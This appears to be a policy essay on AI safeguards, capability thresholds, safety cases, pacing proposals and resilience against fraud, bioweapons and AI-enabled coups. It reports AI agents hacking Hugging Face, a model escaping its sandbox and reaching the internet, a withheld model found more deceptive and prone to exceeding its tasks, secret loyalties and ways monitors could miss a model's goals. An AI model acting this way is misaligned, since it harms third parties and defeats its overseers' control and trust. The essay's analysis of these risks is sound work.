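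The developer's own staff have more access than any customer. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, although nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a test by another trusted user, the AI Security Institute. Vetting the user could not have prevented either incident, and the lighter safeguards for trusted users leave fewer barriers against a misaligned model.

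### When the trusted user has harmful ends

Verification can establish who people are and whom they work for, but granting access on that basis assumes that people in respectable positions have good intentions. The chair of a pension fund's trustees could pass every identity check while planning to steal from the fund. The chair could truthfully say that the fund had authorised a test of its defences, receive a detailed plan for defeating them, and then use it. Assuming good intentions could be disastrous when the user is the head of a government or an AI company.

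*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which a few people use advanced AI to seize a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers or officials could refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass security tests and later help that person take power. Or a few senior people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

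Exclusive access is the danger most closely connected with tiered access. A coup would need a long plan involving many people's reactions, the kind outsiders would find hardest to recognise. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

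Current programmes meet these proposals only in part. Anthropic's ban on election interference applies to every tier, including government testing teams, but a company's rule constrains its own leaders only if someone else can enforce it. Logging has the same weakness. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's new system for business customers, automated monitoring continues but the customer stores the records. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This keeps the customer's business confidential and could work well against a dishonest employee, but if the dishonest person runs the company, their subordinates would be reviewing the evidence.

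The US government tests Anthropic's models before release, helps decide who gets Specialized Access, and was among the first users of Astra's advanced cyber functions. In June it also showed that it could cut off everyone else's access. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. None of this is evidence of harmful intent, but a government with harmful ends would already have influence over who could use the same tools to resist it.

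Sharing a system widely reduces the danger that one user will have capabilities nobody else can match, but it gives more people the chance to misuse or leak the system. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 1% chance per year of misusing or leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five organisations and about 87% with 200. If one of the 200 misused its copy, the other 199 would have similar tools to respond with. That would reduce the danger much more in politics than in biology, where a single release of a pathogen could be enough to cause widespread harm. Developers can reduce the risk by running the system on their own computers instead of handing out its weights, because they can then log its use and withdraw access.

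Someone also has to decide which ends count as harmful. A police force could pass every check when it asks for a plan to find the organisers of a banned protest, while organisers who ask how to avoid the police might look like criminals. Verification makes this worse if it gives more help to whichever side has official status. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also judges the new applications. An outside body could hear appeals and inspect the logs of the most privileged users, including government agencies. To protect against a coup, it would need the power to act without permission from the government or company it was inspecting.

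## Preparing safeguards before models outplan people

Most safeguards take months to build. To build a classifier, a developer has to write the rules, generate training examples, pay people to attack it and fix the weaknesses they find. An outside inspection body has to hire and train staff, and a bank has to change how its clerks release large payments. If this work starts only when a model becomes dangerous, the developer must either hold the model back until the safeguards are ready or release it with too little protection.

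Some mistakes can't be undone. Nobody can recall published model weights, for example. And once models plan much better than people, reviewers will struggle to judge a new safeguard, because they won't recognise all the plans it ought to stop. It is easier to test the safeguard first on plans that people still understand, then watch how its performance changes as models improve. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND's researchers commonly find that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins.

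### How long a release must wait

Let S be the number of months a developer needs to build and test its safeguards, and C the number of months until its models have the dangerous capability. If both clocks start today, the release must wait

W = S − C months, or zero if C is larger.

If safeguards are 12 months away and the capability is 9 months away, a company that waits for the safeguards is delayed by 3 months. If AI progress doubles in speed but the safeguards still take 12 months, the capability arrives after 4.5 months and the delay grows to 7.5 months. A company that would accept the shorter delay might not accept the longer one, especially if a competitor is close behind.

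AI may speed up the safeguards too. If it doubled the speed of all the safeguard work, that work would take 6 months and the wait would be 1.5 months. But some of the work, such as manually testing for jailbreaks or negotiating new procedures with a bank's customers, depends on people. If half of the 12 months can't be shortened and AI halves the rest, the safeguards would take 6 + 3 = 9 months and the wait would be 4.5 months.

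The forecast will also be uncertain. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in 5, 9 or 13 months. The average is still 9, but there is a one-in-three chance that it arrives seven months before the safeguards are ready. Starting early may waste some money on safeguards that aren't needed for a while, but a developer that starts only when its tests detect the capability will always go the full 12 months without them.

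A sudden acceleration is a realistic concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that those companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories warn that society may need to buy time and that the tools for doing so don't exist yet. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### From a threshold to a decision

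In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out a procedure in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards at each capability threshold, and prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies shared many of these elements, including conditions for halting development and a commitment to test models in ways that don't understate their abilities.

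The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The stricter rule makes sense because a model at that level could do serious damage while OpenAI is still training and testing it.

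Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because better software around the model can bring out abilities that the test missed. OpenAI may also treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out.

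The company then has to test the safeguards as well as the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's tests included checking what the model did after an automated reviewer rejected one of its actions. The model could stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command or exploit a weakness in the reviewer's settings. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reports that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

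Finally, someone has to decide which safeguards to adopt. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board, so the procedure depends on people delaying a product when the delay would hurt their own organisation.

### Company frameworks and the law

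Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same general pattern with different triggers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one. One level covers harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This level is closer than the thresholds for biology or hacking to the political and fraudulent plans that are hard to catch with filters.

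Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Some of the strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry instead of promises by one company. The policy also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on expected progress rather than what current models had done. Using forecasts to trigger the threshold lets preparation start earlier, in line with the lead-time calculation.

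These policies began as voluntary promises, but two sets of rules now give them some legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents to the state, and not to punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. In the European Union, companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, document the results for regulators, and report serious incidents.

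OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the code. The document covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but the company mostly decides for itself what is acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires OpenAI to get a regulator's approval before a release, so they mainly make broken promises easier to detect and punish.

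Both rules also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and most thefts from pension funds would fall well below that threshold. The company calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control come closest to measuring planning directly. A model at the highest tier exceeds the best human experts on most complex projects and can carry out detailed, many-step plans without detection, even when its reasoning is monitored. These tiers are largely exploratory too. The tests meant to identify a top-tier model might no longer work once a model reached that level, so preparation would have to start at a lower tier.

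### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together into one structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, divides the claim into parts, and gives evidence for each. Suppose the pension fund wants to show that its agent can't steal the reserves. The case might rest on three claims:

- The bank will not release a large payment until a trustee confirms it.
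- The agent can't imitate or intercept the confirmation.
- A monitor will detect attempts to avoid the limit by making many small payments.

If the trustees were 95% confident in each claim and the doubts were independent, they could be only about 86% confident that all three were true. Writing the argument out makes its weakest part easier to find. The argument should also include the conditions under which it expires, such as the fund giving the agent a new tool or replacing the agent with a better planner.

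In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear reactors. Its proposal would move the safety argument from release to training, where the danger arises.

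Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can control the speed of AI development. A rule that blocks only dangerous deployments may come too late, and it doesn't address other dangers, such as the theft of research that lets someone else build a dangerous model. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Decisions would then rest on disputed judgements made under commercial pressure, and could legitimize dangerous work.

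The second objection is more serious because a company can correct the timing by asking for the safety case earlier, but it can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. For a strong planner, much of the evidence would come from tests that the model may recognise and from reasoning that is harder for monitors to read. A safety case based on controls outside the model, like the bank's confirmation, would be more convincing because fewer of its claims depend on what the model intends.

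### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 while the company was running them on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox. The framework's rule about safeguards during development did not apply, because Astra was not the model involved and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework's strictest precautions applied only at a higher level of danger than the one that caused the incident.

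OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then examined each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

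OpenAI used to monitor mainly the work it considered riskiest, rather than every training run or internal use that involved tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Like Anthropic's misuse filters, the system uses probes to select activity for automated investigators, which need more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

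A model can write a lot in an hour, but some of the plans a monitor has to stop take longer than that to carry out. The fastest successful attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network took more than five hours. The main uncertainty is whether the monitor would detect the plan, since a model's written reasoning may not reveal its goals. Monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company under competitive pressure would have a reason to cut it back.

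Astra's assessment shows the value of acting before a risk is confirmed. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capability and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI was able to release Astra 27 days after the first warning partly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first released a model rated High for hacking.

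The new controls did not stop a research model from gaining limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually tests the barriers with its strongest models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

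Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, since most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The two pauses support that decision, because they were responses to failures the company had not planned for and gave it time only after the danger had appeared.

### Models held back

OpenAI has also withheld a finished model. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in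 November.

This is what a release standard is supposed to do, and no law required it. OpenAI also lost little more than a month or two, because a successor was close. A company whose next model was a year away would find the same decision much harder.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it judged did not yet meet the standard that more capable models need. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

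Anthropic's second step was to delay the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. The extra staff could matter more than the delay, because they shorten the time needed to prepare the safeguards.

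### Proposals for more time

A company that waits alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
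2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future models.
5. The government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities had outrun its safety and security.

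The third part addresses the weakness in OpenAI's chain of decisions, since an evaluator inside the company can check whether it follows its procedures. Anthropic has already given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture. But a company that invites evaluators in can withdraw their access if it dislikes their findings. A legal right of entry, like a bank supervisor's, would make them more independent.

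OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The site ai-today.org, in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI has left the exact threshold open. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is

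perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next in a text. A model that always gave the right fragment a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2. The measure is easy to compute and compare. It is an incomplete guide to planning, because a company can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's plans without making it better at predicting text. It would have to be one measure among several, as OpenAI intends.

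Neither proposal is law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that a business maintaining many small custom models could not. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies.

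Fixed costs do burden small companies more. An audit that costs $20 million is 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. But a rule limited to frontier models would not apply to most small custom models. If the law defined the frontier by a fixed level of ability, small companies would reach that level as the cost of building models fell, and legislators would have to decide whether the danger still justified the expense. VandeHei and Allen also point out that safety advocates worry about small models, particularly ones that people can download and modify.

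Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and thinks regulation should supplement that liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Liability might work reasonably well against fraud, since a defrauded pension fund could sue the developer for its losses. It would work badly against an epidemic or a coup, because the damage could exceed everything the company owned, or leave no court able to hear the case.

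### How much time a delay buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of the group's proposal. Under that proposal, auditors would check how companies use their computers, and rules would cap the share of computing power used to make models more capable.

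| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps to improve later ones | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two points |
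| A 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027 | about a year before AI progress accelerates explosively |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The figures are medians from uncertain models, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. That figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the delayed run can start with better methods.

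Six more weeks could be valuable if the company uses them to secure its model's weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, as forecast. But by that forecast, Anthropic's delay gives almost no extra time to anyone else, such as a bank that needs a year to change its procedures. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

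Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if nothing improved during each wait, and the point of no return were six model generations away, the total gain would be 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may be on course for disaster should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead.

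Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. Waits of a few months could make a real difference if one or two years of careful work would be enough, but if alignment needs a decade, only an international agreement would provide the time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that nobody has yet settled what "pacing" would involve, and that without workable designs, policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed one.

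### Stopping plans that get out

Some harmful plans will reach people who want to use them, through jailbreaks, stolen accounts or downloaded models. The remaining defences are the obstacles to carrying out those plans. These obstacles don't depend on which model wrote the plan, and most work even if no defender has seen it.

A person with a plan for a biological weapon still needs materials. Many companies make DNA to order, and screening software can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the order. Better AI can make this screening less effective. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned,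 though improved software caught most of them. The researchers kept the details confidential, which gave suppliers time to make the repairs.

The share of suppliers that screen orders matters as much as how accurately they screen. Screening is voluntary in much of the world, and a customer refused by one supplier can try another. If suppliers with 90% of the market screened perfectly, they would stop careless buyers, but a persistent buyer could still look for a supplier in the other 10%. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would therefore add more protection than one might expect from covering the last 10% of the market. Suppliers would also need a way to share warnings, because each sees only its own orders.

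For cyberattacks, the equivalent is early access for defenders, which Project Glasswing provided for about two months. Astra's head start was shorter. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". Few organisations can repair their systems in days, so the longer restriction on Astra's most advanced cyber functions probably protected them more than the head start did. However, it left organisations outside the programme exposed to attackers who already had other strong models. OpenAI was also telling the maintainers of the affected software about two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found during testing.

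Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Most plans for fraud or political control are open-ended, so on this view society may have more time to prepare for them than AI's results in hacking suggest. They want that time used for institutional reform.

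Resilience has an important advantage against superhuman plans because it doesn't require anyone to understand them. The bank's confirmation call can stop a fraud even if nobody noticed its earlier steps, whether a thief or the fund's own agent planned it.

But a good planner will look for ways around a known obstacle, perhaps by persuading the trustees that the payment is genuine, so the defenders' institutions have to adapt too. A bank can change a procedure within months, but the courts, independent officials and free press that would obstruct a plan to seize a country take decades to build.
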